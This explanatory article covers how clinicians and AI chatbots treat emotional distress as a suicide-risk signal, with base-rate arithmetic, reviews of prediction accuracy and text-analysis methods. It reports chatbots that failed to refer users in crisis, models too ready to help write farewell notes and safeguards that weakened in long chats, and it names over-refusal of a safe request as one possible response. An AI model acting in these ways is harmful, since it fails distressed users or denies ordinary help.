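# Emotional distress as a risk signal, and its false positives on vulnerable users

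## What does it mean to treat distress as a warning sign?

Emotional distress is suffering that people describe as sadness, despair, loneliness, fear or anger. Doctors, teachers and helpline volunteers listen for it because a distressed person may be in danger, and online platforms and AI companies now search for it automatically in what people type. A distress cue is a word, tone or statement that suggests emotional suffering, whether or not it mentions suicide. Both "I can't stop crying" and "I want to die" are distress cues. Treating such a cue as a warning sign means inferring from it that the writer may hurt themselves or somebody else. That inference involves several states of mind that are easy to confuse.

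### Distress, ideation, intent and malicious intent

OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that emotional distress exists in all human societies, but that conversations that raise safety concerns are extremely rare.

Suicidal ideation means thoughts of being dead (passive ideation) or of killing oneself (active ideation), with or without a plan. It often accompanies distress, but researchers measure the two separately. *The Use of Mobile Assessments for Monitoring Mental Health in Youth*, a review of earlier reviews, lists low mood, hopelessness and loneliness as risk factors that rise and fall alongside ideation, but a person can have all three without thinking about suicide.

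Suicidal intent goes beyond wanting to die, because the person means to act. In *Mapping the Timescale of Suicidal Thinking* (2023), Coppersmith, Ryan and colleagues asked 105 adults who had had suicidal thoughts in the past week to rate how much they wanted to kill themselves and how strongly they intended to do it, several times a day for six weeks. Thirty-one of them rarely reported intent but reported desire more often. Even in a group chosen for recent suicidal thinking, wanting to die was a poor indicator that someone was about to act.

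Malicious intent, the intention to harm other people, is separate from distress and suicide risk, not a more severe form of them. A person can be close to a suicide attempt without wishing anyone else harm, or plan an assault without being distressed. Suicide risk and malicious intent get confused because anger and despair can be signs of either.

Clinicians distinguish between types of suicidal thoughts and behaviour. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used structured interview, ranks suicidal thoughts in five levels: a wish to be dead, non-specific active thoughts of suicide, thoughts that include a method, intent to act, and intent with a plan. *Urgent Psychiatric Consultations for Suicidal Ideation and Behaviors in Italian Adolescents*, a hospital study, defines preparatory behaviour as any act that prepares the person for an imminent attempt. An attempt is aborted if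 the person chooses to stop before any injury, and interrupted if someone or something else stops them. A completed act counts as an attempt if it causes any damage and the person had any intent to die. Self-harm without a wish to die, which clinicians call non-suicidal self-injury, is a distinct behaviour, though it often occurs in the same people and raises the risk of later suicidal behaviour.

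Bryan and colleagues (2023), in *Rapid intensification of suicide risk preceding suicidal behavior*, contrast staged models of suicide risk with a "multiple pathways" model. In the staged models, people move from passive suicidal thoughts to active ones and then to action, with fewer people reaching each stage. In the multiple pathways model, there is no fixed order, so a person who has only wished to be dead may go straight to suicidal behaviour. If that is right, the absence of a stated plan is weak reassurance.

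Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, write that people can move toward crisis and back toward stability "sometimes within a single conversation". The measurements by Coppersmith and colleagues make this plausible, although they did not study chatbot conversations. Some of their surveys came ten minutes apart, in bursts of an hour. When two consecutive ratings fell less than 45 minutes apart, they differed about a third of the time, for both desire and intent. Some of those changes may have been a single point on an eleven-point scale, so the figure overstates how often anyone's danger shifted. The duration estimates are more informative. Elevated states lasted one to three hours on average, and intent subsided sooner than desire. Surveys spaced hours apart had put the length of a spell of severe desire at 9.5 hours, but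 with the ten-minute surveys the estimate dropped to 1.4 hours. A conversation that lasts all evening could therefore start before an episode does, or continue after the episode that prompted it has ended.

Neither a clinician nor a machine observes any of this directly. Both depend on people disclosing their suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and people choose whom to tell. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) recounts the case of Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Saltz and Leibowicz note that many people don't tell others because they fear involuntary hospitalisation. A chatbot may therefore receive the only disclosure a person makes.

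### One message, step by step

Suppose a user writes, "My mum died in March and I can't see the point of anything without her. Can you help me write to her bank?" The user is asking for help with a letter, but the remark about not seeing the point of anything is a distress cue. It could express grief alone or passive suicidal thoughts, and that sentence alone isn't enough to tell which.

Companies' safeguards differ, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have published enough to show roughly how they typically work. One early part is a classifier. In a December 2025 post on users' wellbeing, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, described its classifier as a small AI model that scans active conversations for moments when further support might help. A classifier of this kind typically turns text into a score, and a score above a threshold set by engineers triggers an action. "Can't see the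 point of anything" raises the score, and "write to her bank" probably does little to lower it.

The classifier may look for more than danger. Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm extends detection to users who want advice on helping someone else in distress, and to fiction with significant themes of suicide or self-harm, so it can flag a novelist as intended. A flag in such a system means that a helpline number might be useful to someone, which is a much weaker claim than saying the user is at risk.

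The main model, which writes the reply, also reads the cue as part of the message's meaning, and its training shapes how it responds. OpenAI explained in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its models are trained to shift into supportive language when someone writes that they want to hurt themselves, and to steer that person toward help. By October 2025, OpenAI had also told its models to pay closer attention to indirect signals, and it was rerouting some sensitive conversations to models it considered safer. The grieving user's remark is an indirect signal of this kind. Because the classifier and the main model work separately, they can produce conflicting results. A crisis notice may appear above an ordinary letter to a bank, or the letter may come with a paragraph about helplines but no notice.

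Earlier context may change the reading again. Within one conversation the model can see earlier messages, but it doesn't always use them well. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could weaken over very long exchanges, so that a model which offered a helpline at the first mention of intent might later give an answer it should have withheld. Since then the company has also carried context from one conversation to another. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only where a serious concern makes them relevant. If the same user had written a week before about wanting to join his mother, a note of that remark would make the bank letter look less like paperwork and more like putting his affairs in order, even if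 his new message contained no warning sign.

Notes on earlier signs of distress can reveal a crisis that no single message shows. In OpenAI's internal tests of long conversations, the added safeguards improved safe responses by 50% in suicide and self-harm cases. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may be mistaken, and a mistaken note would affect how every later message it was applied to is interpreted. The company also checked that ordinary chats did not get worse, and users showed no meaningful preference either way. But that comparison would barely register a worse experience for the people most likely to acquire a note, who are those who have sounded distressed before.

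The user then meets one of several outcomes:

- **A normal reply.** The model writes the letter, perhaps with a word of condolence.
- **A crisis banner.** On Claude's website a notice points to helplines; Google's Gemini has both a general "Help is available" panel and a one-touch link to crisis lines, which Bell and Richardson (2026) described in *An update on our mental health work*.
- **A changed reply.** The model asks how the user is coping before it turns to the bank, or adds a referral. If the referral takes the place of the letter, the reply is a deflection: a referral, disclaimer or change of subject instead of engagement.
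- **A refusal.** The model declines to engage with what the user said or asked. Refusing a request for self-harm instructions is what the companies intend. Refusing to help with a letter to a bank would be over-refusal, since any careful reader would judge the request safe.
- **Human review.** A person looks at the conversation and may bring in someone else, which is escalation.

What happens at human review depends on whether the user seems to be a danger to themselves or to others. For self-harm, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional scheme in which an adult names a friend or relative in advance. After an automated flag, ChatGPT warns the user that it may notify that person, and trained reviewers then decide whether to send a brief alert that includes none of the chat. For harm to others, OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes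 a different process, in which reviewers can ban the account and the company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI says it uses human review partly because automated systems may pick up worrying signals "without fully capturing intent or nuance". If the grieving user had written "I could kill the doctor who sent her home", the message might have gone through this second process instead, even though the grief was the same. Whether a friend or the police heard about it would then depend on a reviewer's guess about what the anger meant.

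### Counting right and wrong flags

Whatever follows a flag, one can count how often flags are right. Imagine 1,000 messages, each containing some distress cue, and suppose that someone knows the truth about every writer. Twenty of the writers are in danger. The classifier produces these results:

| | Writer in danger | Writer not in danger | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 16 true positives | 49 false positives | 65 |
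| Not flagged | 4 false negatives | 931 true negatives | 935 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all tested cases that are risky, here 20 of 1,000, or 2%. Sensitivity, which engineers call recall, is the share of risky cases that the test flags, here 16 of 20, or 80%. Specificity is the share of cases without the risk that the test does not flag, here 931 of 980, or 95%. Positive predictive value, also called precision, is the share of flagged cases that are truly risky, here 16 of 65, or about 25%.

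So a test that is right about 95% of the safe writers is still wrong about three-quarters of the people it flags. The arithmetic behind this is short:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

With these numbers, the share of flags that are correct is 0.016 ÷ (0.016 + 0.049), or about 25%. The 0.049 represents the false positives, and it is large because nearly all the writers are not in danger. If 200 of the 1,000 writers were in danger instead of 20, about 80% of the same test's flags would be correct. Real base rates on a general-purpose chatbot are lower than in this example, since OpenAI estimated that only about 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

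Engineers can trade one kind of mistake for the other by moving the threshold. Lowering it might catch 19 of the 20 writers in danger but also flag 196 of the others, and precision would fall to about 9%. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

The table also depends on what "in danger" means. If it means "distressed", the grieving user is a true positive. If it means "has suicidal thoughts", his classification depends on what he meant, and if it means "intends to act", he is very probably a false positive. An accuracy figure for a distress detector means little unless we know which of these states its makers were trying to detect.

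### Two errors, and the people most exposed to them

Someone who treats distress as a warning sign can wrongly judge a distressed person to be dangerous, to themselves or to others, or can miss a person who is in danger. Saltz and Leibowicz find both errors in ordinary clinical practice, where a patient labelled low-risk may soon act on thoughts they never voiced, and a patient labelled high-risk may no longer be in acute distress and may suffer harm inside the mental health system.

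Under-response means missing a real crisis, as in the table's four false negatives, or recognising one without taking the steps it calls for. Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on research in which chatbots spotted distress well but often failed to refer users to help. Fried and Mills (2026), in *AI safety gaps*, described an evaluation by the nonprofit Transluce, which simulated more than 50,000 conversations with users in suicidal or psychotic states. Most models were too willing to help with tasks such as writing farewell notes, even when the user's distress was apparent.

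Both errors do the most harm to vulnerable users, meaning people whose circumstances make a crisis more likely or a mistaken response more harmful. Saltz and Leibowicz's examples of people at higher risk of a crisis include young people, LGBTQ+ people and especially transgender youth, veterans, American Indian and Alaska Native communities, and people with conditions such as depression, bipolar disorder, schizophrenia or post-traumatic stress disorder. They single out minority groups as more exposed to harm from a mistaken response, because these groups face a higher risk of violence when the police respond to a mental health emergency. Many people are vulnerable in both ways. A recent bereavement or a spell of isolation can also make someone vulnerable for a few months.

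Vulnerable users show more signs of distress in chatbot conversations partly because they are more distressed and partly because they have fewer other places to talk about it. By some estimates, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment, and cost, waiting lists, stigma and distrust of institutions keep many of them away. A chatbot is available at any hour and seems private, which makes it attractive to someone who fears what might happen if they told a doctor or called a helpline.

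Vulnerable users who repeatedly express distress are more likely to face a false alarm. The invented classifier wrongly flags 5% of the safe messages it scores, so a person who is not in danger and sends one message containing a distress cue has a one-in-twenty chance of being flagged. Over twenty such messages, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 64% if each message is independent. The messages will not be quite independent, because people repeat themselves and a classifier that misreads a phrase once will tend to misread it again, so false alarms would be concentrated on particular people. But real crises are also more common among vulnerable users, so a flag on one of them is more likely to be right. Raising the threshold to reduce their false alarms would also leave more of their real crises unflagged.

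## How well do distress and suicidal thoughts predict suicide?

Real methods of predicting suicide do worse than the hypothetical classifier, which flagged 80% of the writers in danger and only 5% of the others. Psychiatrists have tried single warning signs, questionnaires, biological tests, their own judgement and, more recently, machine learning. Researchers have followed the patients, often for years, and counted how many died by suicide. Nearly all of this evidence comes from clinics and hospitals, so it concerns what people told a professional or what their records contained, not what they typed online.

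### Suicidal thoughts on their own

In *Risk factors for suicidal thoughts and behaviors* (2017), Franklin, Ribeiro and colleagues pooled 3,428 results from 365 studies spanning fifty years. Each study had measured a possible risk factor first and recorded suicidal thoughts or behaviour later. No single factor predicted attempts or deaths much better than chance. Teismann, Janssen and Heering note in *Suicide risk assessment* (2026), a review for clinicians, that prediction had not improved over those fifty years.

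Suicidal thoughts are the distress cue closest to suicide, so one might expect them to predict it better than low mood or loneliness. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies covering about 4.7 million people, of whom 5,811 died by suicide. Overall, the odds of suicide were about 3.4 times as high among people who had expressed suicidal ideation as among those who had not. Results varied widely, with odds ratios in individual studies ranging from 0.28 (a lower risk) to 81.

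Expressed suicidal ideation had a sensitivity of 41% and a specificity of 86% for later suicide. In the 29 cohort studies, 1.7% of people who had expressed ideation died by suicide over an average of nine years. The rate was 3.9% among those who were psychiatric patients and 0.3% among those who were not.

McHugh and colleagues had expected suicidal ideation to work better as a test outside psychiatry, where patients have fewer other problems that could obscure the link with suicide. The association was no stronger there, and sensitivity was much lower, at 22% compared with 46% among psychiatric patients. Specificity was higher, at 96% compared with 81%. Fewer people voice suicidal thoughts outside psychiatric care, so using those thoughts as a warning sign produces fewer false alarms but misses more of the people who die by suicide. Users of a general-purpose chatbot probably resemble this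 group more than they resemble psychiatric inpatients.

The content of the thoughts seems to matter. The pooled odds ratio was 8.5 in the four studies that recorded suicide plans or threats, and 3.0 in the two that recorded a wish to die. This fits the Columbia scale, which ranks a wish to die below a suicide plan, though six studies are weak evidence.

McHugh and colleagues still call asking about suicidal thoughts a central skill for clinicians, because the answer shows how much a patient is suffering, whether or not it predicts suicide. Someone who wants to die for years and never acts on it counts as a false positive in these studies, but may still badly need help.

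### Combining signs into a risk label

Teismann and colleagues raise the objection to single-factor research that no therapist would judge a patient on only one or two factors. Clinicians combine many signs and then label the patient high-risk or low-risk. *Meta-Analysis of Longitudinal Cohort Studies of Suicide Risk Assessment among Psychiatric Patients* (Large, Kaneson and colleagues, 2016) pooled 37 studies that had used at least two factors to define a high-risk group. Over an average of 63 months, 5.5% of the high-risk patients died by suicide, compared with 0.9% of the rest. The label had a sensitivity of 56% and a specificity of 79%, so 44% of the patients who died by suicide had not been in the high-risk group.

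The odds ratio was 4.84, not much higher than for suicidal ideation alone, and even that is probably too high. Large and colleagues found signs that studies with weak results had gone unpublished. In many of the studies, researchers had also tested a long list of variables and kept whichever ones matched the deaths in their own sample, which picks up coincidences. A 1998 Munich study tested 272 variables on a group of patients, 33 of whom had died by suicide, and kept 16, including having more siblings and not being constipated. Newer studies did no better than older ones.

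Treatment could explain some of the false positives. High-risk patients usually get more care, and if that care prevents a suicide, a correct warning is counted as a false positive. But treatment can't explain most of them. Even if it had halved suicides among high-risk patients, only about 11% of those patients would have died by suicide without it.

Carter, Milner and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments*, reviewed 70 studies of formal instruments, mostly psychological scales but also some biological tests. Of the people classed as high-risk, 5.5% died by suicide and 26.3% went on to harm themselves. In the better-conducted evaluations, the self-harm figure fell to 16.1%. Carter and colleagues point out that about 16% of patients whom hospitals treat for self-harm do it again. On that comparison, a high score predicted further self-harm no better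 than knowing that the patient had been treated for it.

Clinicians' unaided judgement has a similar record. Teismann and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of clinicians' predictions about patients leaving inpatient care. About 80% of the patients judged to be at high risk did not injure themselves afterwards, and 70% of the patients who did injure themselves had been judged safe. In *Prediction of suicide attempts*, a study of 1,818 patients, 22% of those followed for six months attempted suicide, and clinicians' assessments predicted these attempts little better than chance.

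The psychiatrist Alex Pokorny followed 4,800 inpatients at a veterans' hospital in Houston and published the results in 1983. Nielssen, Wallace and Large (2017), in *Pokorny's complaint*, report that 96.3% of the patients he classed as high-risk did not die by suicide, and that over half of all the patients who died by suicide had been classed as low-risk. They argue that every prospective study since then has found much the same.

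### Why a strong association predicts so little for one person

An odds ratio of 4.84 is a strong association by the standards of medical research, and it is still compatible with being wrong about nearly everyone. The arithmetic shows why. Among the lower-risk patients in the review by Large and colleagues, about 9 in 1,000 died by suicide, which makes the odds 9 to 991. For a high-risk patient, multiply by the odds ratio:

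(9 ÷ 991) × 4.84 = 43.6 ÷ 991

Those odds equal a probability of 43.6 ÷ (43.6 + 991), or 4.2%. The review's own figure for high-risk patients is 5.5%, which differs because the reviewers pooled the death rates and the odds ratio separately. The high-risk label raises the estimated odds of suicide almost fivefold, but about 958 of every 1,000 patients given that label will not die by suicide in the next five years.

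For the high-risk label to be right more often than wrong, patients given it would need at least even odds of suicide. Starting from odds of 9 to 991, that would take an odds ratio of about 110. The highest odds ratio in the 71 studies that McHugh and colleagues collected was 81.

Teismann and colleagues describe a study of more than 80,000 people who filled in a depression questionnaire. Over four years, 1 in 3,000 of those who reported no suicidal thoughts died by suicide, compared with 10 in 3,000 of those who had such thoughts almost every day. This difference matters a great deal to someone planning services, who should expect about 330 suicides in four years among 100,000 people with almost daily suicidal thoughts, compared with about 33 among 100,000 people with none. But a doctor seeing one patient with almost daily suicidal thoughts knows only that the patient has about a 1 in 300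 chance of dying by suicide in that time, and the questionnaire doesn't show which patients will die.

A more accurate test would still produce many false positives, because suicide is rare even among psychiatric patients. Pokorny calculated that a test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity, used on inpatients with a suicide rate of 0.5% a year, would be wrong about two-thirds of the people it flagged.

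Clinicians also have to decide what to do tonight or this week, and fewer deaths occur in shorter periods. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who had just left a psychiatric hospital, using accuracy figures from Large and colleagues. They estimated about 77 false positives for each correct prediction over a year, and about 4,600 over a single day. The daily figure may be too pessimistic, because the model assumes that a sign is no more accurate the day before a death than years earlier. Suicidal intent can come and go within hours, so a sign observed during an episode might predict suicide much better than one recorded at hospital admission. McHugh and colleagues could not answer that question, because most of their studies had measured ideation once and then followed people for years.

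### People who die without having voiced suicidal thoughts

False negatives are at least as serious a problem. In the studies that McHugh and colleagues reviewed, about 60% of the people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when researchers or clinicians assessed them. Outside psychiatric settings, the figure was nearly 80%.

The assessments often took place long before the death, and McHugh and colleagues think it likely that many of these people became suicidal only later, so this figure should not be read as the share who lied at their last appointment. Others did hide their suicidal thoughts. *Psychiatry in the Digital Age*, a review of digital tools in psychiatry, notes that patients often conceal or deny suicidal thoughts before an attempt, or cannot accurately judge their own emotional state. Teismann and colleagues put the share of suicidal people who tell nobody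 at 50 to 60%. They also cite surveys in which 11 to 17% of people who had attempted suicide reported having had neither suicidal thoughts nor a plan beforehand, so these people might have truthfully denied suicidal thoughts even the day before.

Many people who die by suicide could have been asked about suicidal thoughts beforehand. About 45% see a primary care provider in the month before their death, and 19% have contact with mental health services, according to figures quoted in the same review of digital psychiatry.

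In the pooled figures, about 59% of the people who later died by suicide had expressed no suicidal thoughts, compared with 86% of those who did not die by suicide. The ratio of these figures is 0.69, so the absence of suicidal thoughts lowers the odds of suicide by only about a third, and by about a fifth outside psychiatric settings. Most people who express no suicidal thoughts will not die by suicide, but this is mainly because suicide is rare. McHugh and colleagues therefore warn clinicians that a distressed patient without suicidal thoughts may still be at higher risk than other people.

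A low-risk label can make this worse. Teismann and colleagues observe that clinicians typically do little to prevent suicide in patients with this label, who may leave hospital with little or no follow-up.

### Machine learning on health records

*Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon, Johnson and colleagues, 2018) describes models built from health records and depression questionnaires in seven large American health systems. The 5% of mental health visits with the highest risk scores preceded 48% of the suicides over the following 90 days, while a random 5% would have preceded about 5% of them. Even so, a suicide followed only about 0.3% of these high-scoring visits.

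In *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (2019), Belsher, Smolenski and colleagues reviewed 64 models covering more than 14 million people. Most of the models distinguished higher-risk from lower-risk people well overall. But in most of them, no more than 1% of the people flagged as at risk of suicide died by suicide.

*Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) includes 53 studies with 35 million records. In studies that followed whole groups of patients, the algorithms had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95% for suicide. With a suicide rate of 0.7% a year, about 6% of the people flagged would die by suicide. For self-harm serious enough to need hospital treatment, about 17% of the flags would be correct.

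Individual papers often report much better results, partly because of how the studies are designed. Many researchers select patients who harmed themselves and patients who did not, then test whether the algorithm can tell them apart. If half the sample harmed themselves, a flag is far more likely to be right than it would be in a clinic. The design also tends to exaggerate other measures of accuracy. For self-harm, Spittal and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 82% in studies of this type but 46% in those that followed whole groups. They judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

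| What raised the flag | Review | Sensitivity for suicide | Specificity | Flagged people who died by suicide |
|---|---|---:|---:|---|
| Expressed suicidal ideation | McHugh and colleagues | 41% | 86% | 1.7% over about 9 years |
| High-risk label from several factors | Large and colleagues | 56% | 79% | 5.5% over about 5 years |
| Machine learning | Spittal and colleagues | 45% | 95% | 6%, at a suicide rate of 0.7% a year |

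Much of the gain in specificity in the last row comes from where the researchers set the threshold. Spittal and colleagues used results at the 95th percentile where they could, so that only the top 5% of scores counted as a flag. The area under the curve gives a fairer comparison because it doesn't depend on the threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen person who died by suicide had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not, and guessing would score 0.5. The algorithms scored 0.69 for suicide, while expressed ideation alone scored 0.68 in the review by McHugh and colleagues. The two reviews covered different patients, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little reason to think that algorithms using thousands of variables predict suicide much better than a single question about suicidal thoughts.

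### When a weak predictor may be good enough

A flag that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the response is cheap and does little harm. In *Accuracy Requirements for Cost-effective Suicide Risk Prediction Among Primary Care Patients*, Ross, Zuromski and colleagues (2021) asked how accurate a prediction would have to be to justify either a safety plan with follow-up phone calls or a course of cognitive behavioural therapy. The safety plan cost $96 a year per patient and cut suicide attempts by 17%, while the therapy cost $1,088 and cut attempts by 53%. They counted a programme as cost-effective if it cost $150,000 or less for each extra year of life in full health.

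The required accuracy was low. At a specificity of 95%, a model needed a sensitivity of only 17% to justify the calls and 36% to justify the therapy. The calls were worthwhile if just 0.07% of flagged patients would otherwise die by suicide, and the therapy if about 0.2% would. Several existing models met the standard for the calls. Ross and colleagues compare this with ordinary preventive medicine, where American guidelines recommend anticoagulants for some heart patients once their annual risk of a stroke passes 0.6 to 2%. Most of those patients would not have had a stroke that year, but their prescriptions are not considered errors.

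Acting on suicide risk predictions has small benefits across a population. A model with a sensitivity of 25% and a specificity of 95% would flag roughly 5,000 of every 100,000 primary care patients each year. Calling all of them would prevent about six suicide attempts and 0.5 deaths, while giving them therapy would prevent about 18 attempts and 1.5 deaths.

The argument is weakest in assuming that the help works equally well on people who never asked for it. Most of the evidence for both interventions came from people who had sought emergency care, often after an attempt. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had tested these interventions on outpatients picked out by an algorithm, and that there were no data on whether being picked out would do harm, for instance through stigma. They recommended pilot programmes, not wide use. A more recent defence of prediction, *Suicide risk assessment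 tools and prediction models*, describes OxMIS, a tool that estimates suicide risk in people with severe mental illness. In England, it could save money and slightly improve health if services gave extra care to patients above a 1% risk, though this result also came from an economic model. The same article acknowledges that so many false positives could cause "alarm fatigue", in which clinicians stop paying attention to warnings.

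Spittal and colleagues object that when sensitivity is below 50%, most of the people who will harm themselves don't get whatever help the flag triggers. The objection is strong in a hospital that treats people after self-harm, because the hospital already knows who they are and could offer all of them aftercare. It has less force in primary care, where no health system could phone every patient and the realistic alternative to an imperfect flag may be no call at all. Neither side's figures support using a weak flag to justify coercion. The calculation by Ross and colleagues works because an unnecessary phone call costs little, but an unnecessary stay on a locked ward is much worse for the patient.

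### Official guidance on risk scores

Guidelines in England, Australia and New Zealand now advise clinicians against using risk assessments to predict suicide. The most explicit is NG225, the 2022 self-harm guideline from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which sets clinical standards for England's health service. NICE tells clinicians not to sort patients into low, medium and high risk to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide whom to treat or discharge.

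NICE recommends that a mental health professional carry out a psychosocial assessment after every episode of self-harm, rather than rely on a risk score. The professional tries to build a relationship with the patient, reach a shared understanding of why the self-harm happened, and find out what care the patient needs. In 2025, Spittal and colleagues concluded that machine learning had not given NICE a reason to reconsider its recommendations. Teismann and colleagues still cited them as current in June 2026.

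American advice is less settled. The US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening in primary care, found too little evidence in 2022 to recommend for or against screening for suicide risk, according to *Prevalence of suicide risk among a national sample of individuals*. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recommends asking every patient over 12 in behavioural health services about suicidal thoughts. Asking everyone is compatible with the NICE guideline, which advises against sorting people by predicted risk but not against talking with them about suicide.

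In practice the distinction can blur. *Suicide Risk Assessments Understood as Medical Rituals* notes that clinicians in England must still include a "risk formulation" in a patient's treatment plan. The formulation covers the patient's history, strengths, limitations and current state, which is much the same information the old scales used. The article suggests that this ambiguity may help explain why risk assessment remains so common despite the guidelines. Teismann and colleagues also mention a legal reason. In many countries, clinicians who have not explored a patient's suicidal thoughts in a structured way may face legal consequences if the patient dies, although the law does not typically require them to have predicted the death.

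## What can software learn about suicide risk from words and tone?

Most models that predict suicide from health records draw on diagnoses, prescriptions and questionnaires. A chatbot or a social network usually has none of these, so its software has to work from what people write. Engineers have tried four approaches, roughly in this order: counting emotional words, measuring grammatical habits, training classifiers on labelled examples, and giving instructions to large language models.

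Published accuracy figures often don't distinguish between two tasks. Recognition means finding suicidal thoughts that somebody has put into words, and prediction means working out who will attempt suicide. *Improving ascertainment of suicidal ideation and suicide attempt with natural language processing* (Bejan, Ripperger and colleagues, 2022) describes recognition software that searched medical records for suicidal thoughts and attempts that clinicians had already written down. Recognition is the easier task, and even perfect recognition would predict poorly, because most people who die by suicide had expressed no suicidal thoughts when assessed. Tone interests researchers because it might reveal what people do not state.

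### Counting emotional words

A sentiment lexicon is a list of words that its makers have marked as positive or negative. Software counts the matches in a text and reports the balance. In the grieving user's message about his mother's bank, "died" would typically count as negative and "help" might count as positive. The software would probably find no match in "can't see the point".

*Improving prediction of suicide and accidental death after discharge from general hospitals* (McCoy, Castro and colleagues, 2016) was an early study linking this kind of count to deaths. It analysed the notes that doctors wrote when patients left two large American hospitals. The notes covered 845,417 discharges and 458,053 people, of whom 235 died by suicide over the following years. After the researchers adjusted for diagnoses and demographics, more positive wording was associated with a 30% lower risk of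 suicide. ReachMD, a medical broadcaster, gave "gloomy", "unfortunate" and "sad" as examples of words linked to higher risk, and "lovely", "delightful" and "pleasant" as examples of words linked to lower risk.

These words come from doctors rather than patients. A doctor who calls a patient pleasant may be responding to the patient's mood, a supportive family at the bedside or an easy recovery. The difference in risk is also tiny for any one person, since about 10 in 100,000 of these patients died by suicide each year and a 30% reduction would lower that to 7. A gloomy note may also simply describe a very sick patient. *Temporal Analysis of Patient-Centered Sentiment in Clinical Notes* found that the tone of discharge notes tended to decline among psychiatric patients who died within one to three months, but it counted deaths in general rather than suicides.

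General-purpose lexicons also leave out much of the relevant vocabulary. Bittar, Velupillai and colleagues (2021), in *Using General-purpose Sentiment Lexicons for Suicide Risk Assessment in Electronic Health Records*, checked six of them against 198,451 clinical notes from south London. They first identified words that were unusually common in notes from the weeks before a suicide attempt. "Suicidal" was 2.5 times as frequent there as in other patients' notes, and "A&E" 3.5 times. The names of relatives and close contacts were also more common, perhaps because worried families had been phoning staff. The lexicons contained only 4% to 36% of these words, weighted by how distinctive each word was. Many of the words, such as "ward", "staff" and "alcohol", describe the patient's circumstances and carry no obvious emotion.

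A more recent study, *Enhancing personalized suicide risk prediction for VA patients* (Dimambro, Levy and colleagues, 2026), had similar results. It compared 2,842 American veterans who died by suicide with 14,042 who did not. The two groups were matched on the risk score that the veterans' health system already calculates, so patients' notes could improve prediction only by adding information the score lacked. Models built from lists of emotional and thematic words generally did worse than models that counted every reasonably common word, whatever its meaning. The notes helped most with patients whom the existing score had placed at low or moderate risk.

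Their results for high-risk patients also show that "accuracy" can be misleading. At the threshold the researchers reported, the models flagged none of these patients and so missed every suicide. They were still 81% accurate, because 81% of the test patients had not died.

Extracting facts rather than tone from notes also brings modest gains. *Post-discharge suicide prediction among US veterans* describes software that picked out patients' social and behavioural circumstances. Adding these to one model raised its area under the curve from 0.836 to 0.843 for the six months after discharge.

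### Counting pronouns and absolutes

Some researchers count pronouns and absolutist words instead of emotional words. Heavy use of "I" and "me" may reflect a focus on oneself. Words such as "always", "never" and "nothing" may reflect the all-or-nothing thinking that therapists associate with depression.

Both ideas concern a state of mind rather than a suicide attempt. Someone describing a divorce, a migraine or a job interview also writes "I" in nearly every sentence. The grieving user's "can't see the point of anything" sounds absolute, but so does "nothing fits me any more". Hospital notes can't show how useful pronouns are, because the "I" in a discharge note is the doctor. Bereaved, lonely and depressed people would probably score high on such measures, so software that treated high scores as signs of suicide risk would tend to flag people for being unhappy.

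### Training a classifier, and trusting its labels

A trained classifier learns from labelled texts instead of using a list of words. It adjusts its internal weights until its answers match the labels. Early systems learned from counts of words and phrases. In *Predicting the Risk of Suicide by Analyzing the Text of Clinical Notes*, Poulin, Shiner and colleagues (2014) had data from only 70 veterans who had died by suicide and two comparison groups of the same size. Later systems start from language models that take neighbouring words into account, so they can learn that "dying to see you" is not about death.

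How well any of this works depends on the labels. Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026), in *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, collected public posts from the social network Bluesky in May and June 2025. They kept posts that contained words related to suicide and, for a second collection, words related to mental health more broadly. Llama-3-8B, a small language model from 2024, then labelled about 18,000 posts. In the first collection it judged whether the author was disclosing suicidal thoughts, and in the second whether the author was disclosing mental distress. The researchers trained classifiers to reproduce its answers and scored them with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls with every false alarm and every miss:

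F1 = (2 × true positives) ÷ (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The best distress classifier scored 0.905 at reproducing Llama's labels, but those labels were often wrong. When two people reread 250 of the posts, Llama's labels scored only 0.431 against theirs. Llama had marked 152 of those posts as disclosures of distress, and the readers agreed with 42 of those labels. The readers' judgments are also uncertain, because both worked in computing, neither had clinical training, and they disagreed fairly often about what counted as distress.

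*Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) compares several other collections whose raters are better qualified. CLPsych 2019 contains Reddit users' posting histories, with risk ratings by clinicians for 245 users and by crowdworkers for 621. For Reddit C-SSRS, four psychiatrists rated 500 users on levels based on the Columbia scale. Experts also labeled a Korean collection of 452 posts, but they judged how harmful each post might be, not how much danger its author was in. A desperate plea for help could therefore rank below a calm post that encourages suicide.

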